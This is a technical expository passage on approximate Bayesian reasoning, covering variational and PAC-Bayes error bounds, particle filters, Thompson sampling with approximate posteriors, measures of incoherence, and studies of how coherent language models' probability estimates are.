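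Zhang and Gao's conditions resemble those for the exact posterior. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses near the truth and very little to distant ones that no test can reliably distinguish from it. The result is an upper limit on the approximation's error, and they construct cases in which the approximation converges faster than the exact posterior because the restricted family happens to suit the truth.

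Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, need fewer assumptions because they study *tempered* posteriors, which give the evidence less weight by raising its probability to a power α below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the family contains a distribution whose average KL divergence from the truth is at most ε, and whose KL divergence from the prior is at most n × ε for n observations. The expected error of the approximation is then at most ε(1 + α)/(1 − α). This bound is 3ε when α is 0.5 and 199ε when α is 0.99, and it becomes infinite at α = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior.

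If no hypothesis is true, the bound gains a further term, α/(1 − α) times the KL divergence of the best hypothesis from the truth. The approximation then does nearly as well as the best hypothesis if that hypothesis is close to the truth. (The error on the left is a related divergence that is never larger than KL.)

Many of these results apply only in the limit or contain unspecified constants. Yan, Xu and Wang's *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (2025) proves a finite-sample version of Wang and Blei's theorem that allows the number of unknowns to grow with the data. The theorems also generally describe the best member of the family, while practical algorithms may stop at a worse one, as in the example of A and B. Alquier and Ridgway avoid this problem for logistic regression, where the search has no false peaks, and prove a guarantee that holds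 after a finite number of steps.

### Checking the approximation afterwards

A small KL divergence doesn't ensure that the approximation's mean or variance is even roughly right. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and an approximation q gives a 100% chance of no loss. KL(q ‖ posterior) is less than 0.015 bits, but q puts the expected loss at zero instead of $10,000. The divergence depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on how far apart the outcomes are.

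Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) show in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that a small divergence between the approximation and the posterior doesn't guarantee an accurate mean or variance, even when both distributions have a single peak. When the divergence is below 1.3 bits, the approximate mean can still be off by arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations. Even below 0.18 bits, the exact variance can be arbitrarily many times larger than the approximate one. They report that divergences in practice can easily be larger than these values.

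The *Wasserstein distance* does account for how far apart outcomes are. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 1% of the probability must move by $1 million, so the distance is $10,000. The error in the mean cannot exceed this distance, and a version based on squared distances also limits the error in the standard deviation.

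The Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate, but Huggins and colleagues bound it from above by combining the evidence lower bound with an upper bound on log P(E). The gap between these bounds limits how far the posterior can be from the approximation, and they use the approximation's spread to convert this limit into a bound on the Wasserstein distance. If the resulting bounds are very small, the reasoner can use the approximation directly. If they are moderate, she can use it as the proposal for importance sampling, and if they are large, she should change the approximating family or describe the model differently.

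Huggins and colleagues tested this on a standard data set about a treatment in eight schools, where quantities have a scale of about 10. With one description of the model, the upper bound on the Wasserstein distance was 983, which correctly indicated a poor fit. An equivalent description reduced the bound to 15. The actual error in the means was then 0.14, and importance sampling reduced it to 0.04. The bound was therefore useful for comparing approximations, but 15 was far too loose to show that the second one was accurate.

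The calculation also relies on samples from the approximation. As in importance sampling, these samples may miss an important state and make the estimated limits too small. Huggins and colleagues reduce this risk by using distributions that give more probability to extreme values and by checking the importance weights first. Approximating posteriors is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no fast method can always supply both an accurate approximation and a proof of its accuracy.

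### PAC-Bayes bounds

A *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits how often a reasoner's predictions will be wrong, whether or not her distribution is close to the posterior. The reasoner has a set of predictors, such as rules for recognising a disease from a scan, and n independent examples from the same source as the future cases. She chooses a distribution q over the predictors and, for each new case, draws a predictor from q and follows it.

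Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, examine a bound that Olivier Catoni published in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, every distribution q satisfies

R(q) ≤ r(q) + λ KL(q ‖ prior) + λ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ)

Here R(q) is the expected error rate on new cases, and r(q) is the average error rate on the n examples. Before seeing the examples, the reasoner fixes the prior, which is a distribution over predictors, and a positive number λ. The KL divergence uses natural logarithms.

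Suppose two predictors have equal prior probability. On 500 examples, the first makes no errors and the second is wrong half the time. If q gives all its weight to the first, KL(q ‖ prior) is ln 2, or 0.693. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the four terms are 0, 0.007, 0.030 and 0.025, so the expected error rate is at most 6.2%. If the first predictor had a prior probability of one in a million, the bound would rise to 19.3%.

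Alquier (2021) explains the KL term in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. A reasoner who picks the best of M predictors after seeing the data may pick one that fit the data by luck. The usual allowance for this grows with log M, so it is useless when there are infinitely many predictors. PAC-Bayes bounds replace log M with KL(q ‖ prior), so the allowance depends on how far the data have moved her from her prior.

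Because the bound holds for every q at once, she can use a variational approximation, or any other distribution, without losing the guarantee. She can also choose q to make the bound as low as possible. If q can be any distribution, she does this by multiplying each predictor's prior weight by e^(−r/λ), where r is that predictor's error rate on the examples, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This resembles Bayes' rule, except that it favors predictors that make few errors rather than those that give the evidence a high probability.

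The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, but the prior strongly affects how useful the guarantee is. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most bounds of this type, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how much probability the prior gives to predictors at each error rate on the examples. To get a low bound, the prior must give enough probability to predictors that turn out to have low error rates on the examples.

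Neural network researchers often meet this requirement by using part of the data to build the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that q then usually stays so close to the prior that the remaining data serves as an ordinary test set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) also finds that the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from separate test data.

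The gap between guaranteed and measured error remains in work from October 2026. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) credits PAC-Bayes and compression methods with most of the strongest computable guarantees for deep networks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports upper bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on the error rate of image classifiers that misclassified about 1% of 10,000 new images. Older bounds exceeded 100% for networks with at least 100,000 parameters. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to an error rate of 1% on 10,000 test images gives an upper bound of about 2.2% with 95% confidence, but this requires setting aside data that the reasoner could have used for learning.

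Even a tight bound would not make the reasoner calibrated or protect her from a Dutch book. The bound limits an average error rate, so she could still be badly wrong about a particular kind of case. It also no longer applies if new cases come from a different source.

### Amortized inference

Ordinary variational inference searches for a new q each time new data arrive. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network to map data to an approximate posterior. One training method repeatedly draws a state from the prior, simulates data from that state, gives the network only the data, and adjusts the network to reduce the log loss of its output on the true state. Another maximises the average evidence lower bound. After training, the network may return an approximate posterior for a new data set in a fraction of a second.

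In the first version, the expected log loss is the uncertainty that even the exact posterior would leave, plus KL(posterior ‖ q) averaged over the simulated data sets. The network can change only the KL term, so training reduces that. This is the direction of KL that matters to a forecaster, but the guarantee holds only on average over those data sets.

Suppose this average is 0.001 bits. At most 1% of simulated data sets can then have a divergence above 0.1 bits, since otherwise the average would be higher. But a kind of data that appears once in 10,000 simulations could have a divergence of 10 bits and account for the whole average. A doctor using such a network could get accurate answers for ordinary patients and a confident wrong answer for someone with a rare combination of symptoms. Liu's method of counting simulated signals has the same weakness. The average also guarantees nothing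 about real data that differ from anything the simulator tends to produce.

The average divergence is also hard to measure. New simulations give the network's total log loss, but separating the network's error from the unavoidable uncertainty requires the exact posterior. Comparing two networks on the same simulations is easy, because the unavoidable part is the same for both.

Margossian and colleagues mention that using one network for all data sets also restricts the available approximations. For any one data set, a full search through the original family would find an approximation with at least as high an evidence lower bound. When a case is unusual or the stakes are high, the reasoner can start that search from the network's output or use the output as a proposal for importance sampling. Either option takes more computation but lets her check the approximation for the data she has.

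## Do errors build up when an approximate reasoner keeps updating and acting?

When a reasoner updates repeatedly on new evidence, each approximate posterior becomes the prior for the next update. Each update could therefore inherit the old errors and add a new one. Whether the total error stays small depends largely on whether the thing she is reasoning about changes. If she also acts on her credences, her errors can determine which evidence she sees next.

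### Tracking a changing world

In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (1998), Boyen and Koller studied a reasoner who tracks a changing system through noisy observations. At each step she works out how the system may have changed, applies Bayes' rule to the new observation, and replaces the result with a simpler distribution. Her error is the divergence KL(exact posterior ‖ approximation), computed here with natural logarithms.

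Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and each hour it has a 5% chance of switching. The exact credence that it is working is 90%, but the reasoner's is 70%. An hour later, before any new observation, these credences become 86% and 68%. The KL divergence between them has fallen from 0.12 to 0.09 because the machine may have switched, which makes the old credences less relevant.

Boyen and Koller prove that the divergence always shrinks by at least a certain fraction, the *mixing rate* γ. For each pair of starting states, the smaller of their two probabilities of leading to each next state is added up over all next states, and γ is the lowest total for any pair. For example, a working machine might have a 95% chance of working an hour later and a 5% chance of being broken, with the chances reversed for a broken machine. The smaller probability is then 5% for each of the two next states,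 so γ is 10%.

Applying Bayes' rule to the next observation doesn't increase the divergence on average. If each simplification then adds at most ε, the expected error is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

If each step shrinks the existing error by 10% and adds a new error of 0.01, the limit is 0.1, however long the reasoner continues. An unlikely run of observations can push the error higher for a while, but further changes in the system shrink it again.

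The guarantee weakens quickly as a system gains parts. For twenty independent machines of this kind, the mixing rate of the whole system is at most about one in ten million, because a system that starts with all twenty working and one that starts with all twenty broken are very unlikely to be in the same state an hour later. Boyen and Koller show that the rate returns to 10% if the reasoner's approximation treats the machines as independent, even if the exact posterior does not. If the machines affect one another, the guaranteed rate is lower, and it falls exponentially with the number of other machines each one influences.

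Boyen and Koller tested the method on a model for monitoring freeway traffic, splitting its ten variables into two groups of five. Over 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007 and did not tend to grow, and the method ran about 15 times faster than exact inference. The theorem would have guaranteed almost nothing here, because it gave a mixing rate of only 4 × 10⁻⁸. Even with a new error of 0.01 per step, the limit on the error would have been 250,000. In the experiments, observations typically reduced the error, while the theorem assumes only that they don't increase it on average. When Boyen and Koller grouped the variables without regard to their connections, the average error rose to 0.13.

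### When the unknown quantity never changes

If the machine could never switch, its two starting states would have no next state in common, and the mixing rate would be zero. Old errors would then not be guaranteed to shrink, and the error bound would grow by ε at every step.

Suppose a reasoner is comparing two hypotheses about a coin, and each update inflates her odds by a further 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the new toss, but it doesn't correct earlier errors. After 1,000 tosses, her odds are too high by a factor of about 21,000. In the machine example, the same distortion adds at most 0.01 to the error each hour, and the expected error never exceeds 0.1.

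Strong evidence can still overcome a steady error. If the hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, and the truth is 40%, a typical toss divides the odds in favour of 60% by about 1.08. This outweighs an error that raises those odds by 1% per toss. But if the hypotheses are 49.5% and 50.5%, and the truth is 49.5%, a typical toss divides the odds by only 1.0002. The same 1% error then makes the reasoner practically certain of the wrong hypothesis, although an exact reasoner with the same prior would learn the truth.

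A reasoner can instead keep track of how large her error might be. In *Bounded Conditioning* (1989), Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper divide a problem into separate cases and process the most probable ones first. If the processed cases have 90% of the probability, the upper and lower bounds on any credence are 10 percentage points apart. Suppose new evidence arrives before she has processed the rest, and it has a probability of 10% in each processed case. Its probability in the unprocessed cases could be as high as 100%, so those cases might now have 0.1/(0.09 + 0.1), or 53%, of the total probability. The bounds are still correct, but they may be 53 points apart.

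### Particle filters

A *particle filter* uses sampling to track a changing system. The reasoner keeps a number of possible current states, called particles, and proceeds as follows:

1. Move each particle at random, in the way the real system might change.
2. Weight each one by the probability it gives to the new observation.
3. Draw the same number of new particles from the weighted ones, allowing repeats, and return to step 1.

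The third step concentrates the particles on plausible states, but it can leave many copies of very few states. If only one particle in a thousand is compatible with an observation, all the new particles will be copies of it. Random changes in the system then make the copies differ. For example, of 1,000 copies of a working machine, about 50 will break in the next hour.

If the state never changes, a possibility that disappears from the particles can't return. Suppose 100 particles are evenly split between two fixed hypotheses, and the observations favour neither. The correct credence in each stays at 50%, but the repeated random draws eliminate one of the hypotheses after roughly 140 steps on average. The reasoner is then certain of the other without any evidence for it.

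At any fixed time, the error of a particle filter usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. *Long-term stability of sequential Monte Carlo methods under verifiable conditions* (2012) gives conditions under which a fixed N keeps the error bounded at all times. The argument resembles Boyen and Koller's. If each step adds a sampling error of at most c/√N and multiplies earlier errors by at most ρ < 1, the total error is at most c/(√N(1 − ρ)). With 10,000 particles, c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this bound is again 0.1.

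The usual proof that errors shrink in this way assumes that the probability of reaching any given region in one step is the same, up to a constant factor, from every starting state. The machine satisfies this assumption, but a ship does not, because it can't cross an ocean in an hour. According to *Uniform Time Average Consistency of Monte Carlo Particle Filters* (2008), Pierre Del Moral and Alice Guionnet introduced the assumption to this field, and nearly all later results relied on some form of it. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) calls it unrealistically strong, but reports newer proofs that need much weaker assumptions. Without an error bound that holds for all times, the reasoner may need more and more particles to maintain the same accuracy.

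### Acting on approximate credences

When a reasoner acts on her credences, her errors can also keep her from getting the evidence that would correct them. Researchers study this in *bandit problems*, in which she repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the action she chose. Her regret is the difference between the best action's average payoff and that of the action she chose, added up over all her choices.

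*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple strategy for these problems. In each round, the reasoner draws one sample from her posterior and takes the action that would be best if the sample were true. She therefore takes each action with a probability equal to her credence that it is best. If her posteriors are exact and standard conditions hold, her regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so her average regret per round falls towards zero.

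Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose a commuter chooses each day between a familiar route and a new one. She is 99% sure that the new route is always 10 minutes slower, but it is always 10 minutes faster. With exact Thompson sampling, she has a 1% chance of trying the new route each day, and she discovers her mistake the first time she takes it.

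Now suppose her approximation gives zero probability to the new route being faster. KL(approximation ‖ posterior), which variational inference minimises, is only 0.01. But she never tries the new route, and taking the familiar one gives her no information about the difference between them. Her exact posterior therefore stays at 99% and the divergence at 0.01, and she loses 10 minutes a day forever.

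A small divergence in the opposite direction, KL(posterior ‖ approximation), doesn't prevent steady losses either. Suppose the commuter has tried both routes so often that her exact posterior probability that the new one is faster is almost 1, but her approximation always gives the familiar one a 1% chance of being faster. This divergence is also about 0.01. She keeps taking the slower route one day in a hundred and loses about 1,000 minutes over 10,000 days. Her forecasts would have almost no extra log loss, but her regret still grows in proportion to time.

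Phan and colleagues show that occasional random choices can correct the commuter's failure to explore. On day t, she might choose a route at random with probability 1/t, which means only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 days. These choices never stop altogether, so she tries both routes infinitely often and her exact posterior converges on the truth. A bound on KL(approximation ‖ posterior) then forces her approximation to converge too. For example, if the familiar route has a one-in-a-million chance of being faster under the posterior but a 1% chance under the approximation, the divergence is already 0.08. Regret then grows more slowly than T, even if the permitted error is a large constant, though the theorem doesn't guarantee √T. Random choices don't help a commuter who already explores too much, because her exact posterior is correct and she fails to follow it.

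In simulations with 50 actions, Phan and colleagues found that added exploration reduced the regret of both mean-field variational inference and a method that keeps only five models.

### Conditions that preserve slow regret

Later work has found approximations that need no forced exploration. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) draws samples using Markov chains that move towards higher posterior probability with random noise. The samples become more accurate as data accumulate. For a class of well-behaved problems, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the best possible rate.

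Another approach is to bound the KL divergence between the posterior and the approximation in both directions. In the commuter's case, this rules out two mistakes. Ignoring the new route completely makes KL(posterior ‖ approximation) infinite, and always giving the familiar route a 1% chance makes KL(approximation ‖ posterior) grow without limit as the posterior becomes more certain.

Huang, Lam and colleagues use such a condition for yes-or-no payoffs in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (2022). Their method ranks actions by an optimistic estimate of each payoff, taken from a high percentile of its approximate posterior. The method's regret grows roughly with √T. Huang, Lam and Zhang extend the idea to Thompson sampling in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), where payoffs are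 a weighted sum of known features with d unknown weights. Approximate posteriors keep the usual regret bound, which grows with d^(3/2)√T, if two related divergences stay below some finite limit, however large. A higher limit only worsens the constant factors. They also show that bounding just one of the divergences isn't enough.

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) explains why approximation makes the analysis harder. With exact inference, the true payoffs and the sampled ones have the same posterior distribution, so the reasoner's expected estimate of the best payoff is correct, and a proof only has to bound her error about the action she takes. With approximate inference, the proof also has to bound her error about the best action, which she may never have tried.

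In *ensemble sampling*, the reasoner keeps a fixed collection of models instead of drawing from the posterior. It fits each model to the past data with different random noise added, and in each round follows one model chosen at random. In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) prove that, for d unknown weights and T rounds, a number of models proportional to d log T is enough to match the bound for Thompson sampling. With d/2 models or fewer, regret can grow in proportion to T. The theorem's constants are large, so for ten unknown weights and 10,000 rounds, a 96% guarantee needs about 276,000 models.

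*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, September 2026) reduced the required growth in ensemble size to d log d + d log log T by drawing new noise whenever the accumulated data had changed substantially. In experiments, this version performed about as well as existing methods with far fewer models.

### Does free evidence still help?

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that Good's theorem on free evidence also requires dynamic consistency, meaning that a person must later choose as she would have planned to. An approximate reasoner may not do this.

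Suppose a bet wins $10 if a statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. A reasoner has a credence of 20% in the statement, so she declines. She then takes a free test that comes up positive 60% of the time if the statement is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After a positive result, her credence should rise to 43%, and she should still decline. But she overreacts to evidence by squaring the ratio of the two probabilities, using 9 instead of 3, so her credence rises to 69% and she accepts.

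The chance that the statement is true and the test positive is 12%, and the chance that it is false and the test positive is 16%. She therefore loses 40 cents on average with the free test, when without it she would have lost nothing. With two independent tests, she accepts only if both are positive, as an ideal reasoner would, and gains 40 cents on average.

Underreacting is safer, as when a reasoner moves her credence only part of the way towards the correct one. If she then accepts a bet that she had declined, the bet would look even better at the correct credence. The same reasoning applies to any switch between two options, so evidence never leaves her worse off on average than having none. But she may still do worse with better evidence than with weaker evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers rules that systematically distort the correct posterior, and proves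 that a reasoner is guaranteed to benefit from more informative evidence only if she follows Bayes' rule itself.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies a person who considers a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Free evidence can't lower the expected payoff she can guarantee if she may choose a plan that ignores it, but it can if she has to act on it.

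To use this option well, a reasoner must foresee how she will handle the evidence. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) argues that the usual calculation of the value of information doesn't apply to people with limited computation. If the overreacting reasoner calculated the value of the single test using the credences she would hold after it, she would expect to gain about $1.08 and see no reason to ignore the test.

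## Is a less incoherent reasoner better off?

Approximation often leaves a reasoner with credences that don't quite obey the axioms of probability. Drawing new samples for each question can give "A and B" a higher credence than A, and errors in updating can make today's credences inconsistent with tomorrow's. The Dutch book and accuracy theorems separate coherent credences from incoherent ones, but they don't distinguish a small inconsistency from a large one.

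In 1996, the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but a part that comes closer to one usually works better. The comparison holds only if we can measure incoherence and show that less incoherent credences are better in some way.

### Measuring incoherence

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 60% in A and 60% in not-A. As in the earlier Dutch book example, she will pay $0.60 for a $1 bet on each and is certain to lose $0.20. If each bet returned $100, she would lose $20, so a measure of incoherence has to divide the loss by the size of the bets.

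Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divided it by the amount that either the reasoner or the bettor puts at risk. Their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) added a neutral viewpoint, which counts the total stake of both parties. With several bets, we can add these amounts up or use only the largest, which gives six measures. In the example, the reasoner risks $0.60 on each bet and the bettor $0.40:

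| Sure loss divided by | Sum over the bets | Largest single bet |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner could lose | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| What the bettor could lose | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The total stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose she is equally inconsistent about an unrelated statement, B. Four bets now guarantee a loss of $0.40. Dividing the loss by the largest stake gives 0.4, twice the earlier figure, but dividing it by the sum of the stakes still gives 0.1. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer dividing by the largest stake because the result reflects every inconsistency, while dividing by the sum reflects only the worst one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, suggest using such rates as a guide for people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics.

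Incoherence can also be measured by the distance from the reasoner's credences to the nearest coherent ones. In the example, the two credences must fall by a total of 20 percentage points to sum to 1, so the distance is 0.2, the same as the sure loss. De Bona and Finger (2015) proved that the largest sure loss, with stakes of at most $1, always equals this distance. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, recommends a betting measure and a distance that correspond to each other.

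Half of the proof is the same argument that limited a sampling reasoner's losses. Her prices differ from coherent ones by a total of $0.20, so no set of bets can guarantee a larger loss. By the theorem, there is also always a set of bets that guarantees a loss of the full $0.20.

By this measure, 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60 are equally close to her credences. If we sum the squared changes instead, 50/50 is the single closest point, at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

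### Moving straight towards coherence

Under squared-error scoring, a reasoner with 60% credence in both A and not-A has a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not A is true. At 55% in each the penalty is 0.505, and at 50% it is 0.5. Each of these steps towards coherence makes the reasoner more accurate in either case.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, prove that, in general, a reasoner who moves all her credences the same fraction of the way towards the nearest coherent ones becomes less incoherent and is certain to become more accurate. Distance here is the expected extra penalty from using her credences when the coherent ones are correct, where the penalty is the same one used to measure inaccuracy. For squared error, this is the squared Euclidean distance.

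We can see why by plotting the credence in A against the credence in not-A. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the line between them. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty in each world is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that world's point, 0.5. Moving straight towards the line reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

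For other penalties, the proof assumes convexity, meaning that the penalty for a weighted average of two sets of credences is never more than the same weighted average of their penalties. The nearest coherent credences are more accurate than the reasoner's own in every world, so by convexity any weighted average of the two is also more accurate than the reasoner's own. Some philosophers doubt that every reasonable measure of accuracy is convex.

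The theorem identifies a good direction, but finding it can be hard. Deciding whether a large set of credences is coherent is NP-hard, and finding the nearest coherent set would settle that question. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows that a reasoner also benefits from partial repairs, in which she checks only small groups of statements, such as each statement and its negation, and moves to the nearest credences that pass. Under squared error, this move makes her more accurate in every world, because all coherent credences also pass the checks. Checking groups of a fixed size takes polynomial time, but a bettor who combines more statements may still be able to exploit her.

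### Other ways of reducing incoherence

Suppose the reasoner moves from credences of 60% in both A and not-A to 90% in A and 15% in not-A. Her largest sure loss falls from $0.20 to $0.05. But if A is false, her squared-error penalty rises from 0.52 to 1.53. Lower incoherence therefore doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, as De Bona and Staffel acknowledge.

However, a reasoner's squared distance from coherence exactly equals the largest improvement in accuracy she can guarantee whatever the truth is. For the original reasoner, this is 0.02. Moving to 50/50 lowers her penalty by that much in both worlds, and no other credences lower it by more in both. At 90% and 15%, the largest guaranteed improvement is only 0.00125. The same equality holds for every penalty covered by the accuracy dominance theorem, even those that aren't convex.

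According to a principle called *Graded Accuracy Dominance*, a reasoner is in some sense better the smaller the guaranteed improvement she is passing up. If we accept the principle, every reduction in incoherence counts as an improvement.

One argument for the principle is an analogy with ordinary choices. Someone who turns down a certain gain of 90 units seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a certain gain of 1 unit, even if the second person ends up with less. But the analogy supports a judgement about how well people choose, not how accurate they will be. Someone who cares only about accuracy could accept the whole calculation and still see no reason to prefer 90/15 to 60/60. No conclusive argument for or against the principle is known.

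### Updating incoherent credences

Suppose the reasoner with credences of 60% in A and 60% in not-A sees evidence that has a probability of 80% if A is true and 40% if A is false. Multiplying each credence by the matching probability gives 0.48 and 0.24, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives two thirds and one third. She would have reached the same posterior from 50/50 or 90/90, because rescaling removes the incoherence whatever its size.

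Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that updating undermines rankings of reasoners by their incoherence. If updating includes rescaling, the size of the original incoherence makes no difference afterwards. Without rescaling, the ranking can depend on luck.

In Babic's example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, spread their credences over the possible biases of a coin. A coherent person's credences would total 1. Ben's total is about 3.14, while Ann's is infinite because she gives ever more weight to coins that almost always land tails. Both see one toss and, whichever way it lands, update by the same rule, multiplying their credences by the probability of the result without rescaling. If the coin lands tails, Ben's total falls to 1.57 and Ann's remains infinite. If it lands heads, Ben's total also falls to 1.57, but Ann's falls to exactly 1, so she is now coherent and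 Ben is not.

Babic's example shows that updating can reverse a ranking, but neither person in it becomes more incoherent. Omitting the rescaling also harms coherent reasoners. In the earlier example, someone who started at 50/50 would end with credences of 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 0.6 instead of 1. Babic replies that a person who cares only whether credences are coherent is free to rescale, but anyone who wants to grade incoherence would erase it by rescaling. He does not dispute that reducing incoherence limits losses to a bookmaker.

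De Bona and Staffel instead use the aim of limiting incoherence to choose an updating rule. A person who plans to have a certain credence in A after learning B is in effect willing to bet on A at that price, with the bet cancelled if B is false. They measure the largest sure loss a bettor could impose on her by using her current credences and plans together. Their rule, *tolerant conditionalization*, is that her plans shouldn't increase this loss. For a coherent reasoner, it agrees with Bayes' rule.

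In De Bona and Staffel's example, Jane and Clara both have a credence of 40% in "A and B", 40% in "B but not A", 90% in B and 10% in not-B. The first two add up to 80% when they should add up to 90%, so a set of bets could make either woman lose $0.10 for sure. Jane plans to have a credence of 50% in A if she learns B, and her largest sure loss stays at $0.10. Clara plans to have a credence of 30%, which raises her largest sure loss to $0.23.

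The nearest coherent credences add a total of 10 percentage points to "A and B" and "B but not A". Depending on how the points are divided, A then accounts for between 4/9 and 5/9 of the credence in B, and any plan in this range satisfies the rule. If Jane's credence in not-B were instead 20%, the nearest coherent credences would reduce B to 80%, and the rule would require a credence of exactly 50% in A. The usual calculation, 0.4/0.9, would give 44%.

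With no new evidence, the rule lets the reasoner who has 60% credence in both A and not-A move to any credence in A from 40% to 60%, with the rest going to not-A. De Bona and Staffel offer it as a standard for judging updates, not as a procedure for making them. If she discovers which mistake made her incoherent, she should correct that mistake even if another change would do better by the rule.

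### Exploitability and good decisions

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek agrees that exposure to a Dutch book reveals a defect, but argues that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how useful someone's credences are. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, but the forecaster's credences lead to better decisions.

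Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 20% in heads and 20% in tails. The nearest coherent credences, by squared distance, are 50% and 50%. Suppose he can choose between a safe option, which pays 3 units for heads and 4 for tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 unit for heads and pays 6 for tails. If he uses his 20% credence in heads, he takes the risky option, which is worth 4.6 units on average. If he adopts the 50% credences, he becomes immune to Dutch books but takes the safe option, which is worth only 3.8.

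He would do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails towards 80%. Going halfway towards 50/50 puts him at 35/35, and going halfway towards 20/80 puts him at 20/50. He is equally exploitable at both, but his expected squared error is 0.545 at 35/35 and 0.41 at 20/50. This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem. Moving towards 50/50 is certain to improve his accuracy, but given what he knows about the coin, the other move is better on average.

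Konek proposes measuring the practical value of credences by the average loss from acting on them across many possible decisions. Suppose a person should act on a statement only if her credence in it exceeds some threshold t. She loses t if she acts and the statement is false, and 1 − t if she fails to act and it is true. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, her average loss is half her squared error. With credences of 60% in a statement and 60% in its negation, her losses total 0.26 whether the statement is true or false. With 50% in each, they total 0.25. Levinstein explains that, under natural assumptions, averaging over decisions produces the same kind of penalties that philosophers use to measure accuracy.

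In this case, moving towards the nearest coherent credences also guarantees a practical gain. If a person's decisions correspond to one penalty and she measures accuracy by another, there may be no single move that is certain to improve both. Konek proves that such a move exists for a statement and its negation if the two penalties are similar enough. Squared error and log loss are similar enough, but some other standard pairs are not. Konek leaves open why a person's practical and accuracy penalties should be similar.

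### How coherent are language models?

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can measure their incoherence in detail. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of future events in 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios tested whether a model's probabilities for all the possible outcomes summed to 1, ten whether it gave a broader event at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and ten whether it gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability.

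For almost every combination of model and requirement, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when each question was asked in a separate conversation. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, so that a model could make later answers consistent with earlier ones, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Dragonevskiy found a similar contrast between ways of asking. He tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 600 sets of logically related statements. He used the model's probability of an affirmative answer as its credence in each statement, and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against these credences, per unit of total stake. By this measure, credences of 60% in both A and not-A score 0.1, and the maximum for a statement and its negation is 0.5.

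Within a single question format, the median profit was at most 0.024 for every model. But a bettor could also buy a bet at the price implied by a true-or-false question in English and sell it at the price implied by a yes-or-no question in Russian. The average profit from this trade was 0.151 for the smallest model, 0.021 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

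Dragonevskiy suggests that training to predict text can cause this. Suppose two equally common authors disagree about a statement, and each writes in their own recognisable style 75% of the time and in the other's style the rest of the time. A perfect predictor of their writing assigns the statement a probability of 75% in one style and 25% in the other, because style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's choice of wording is not evidence about whether the statement is true.

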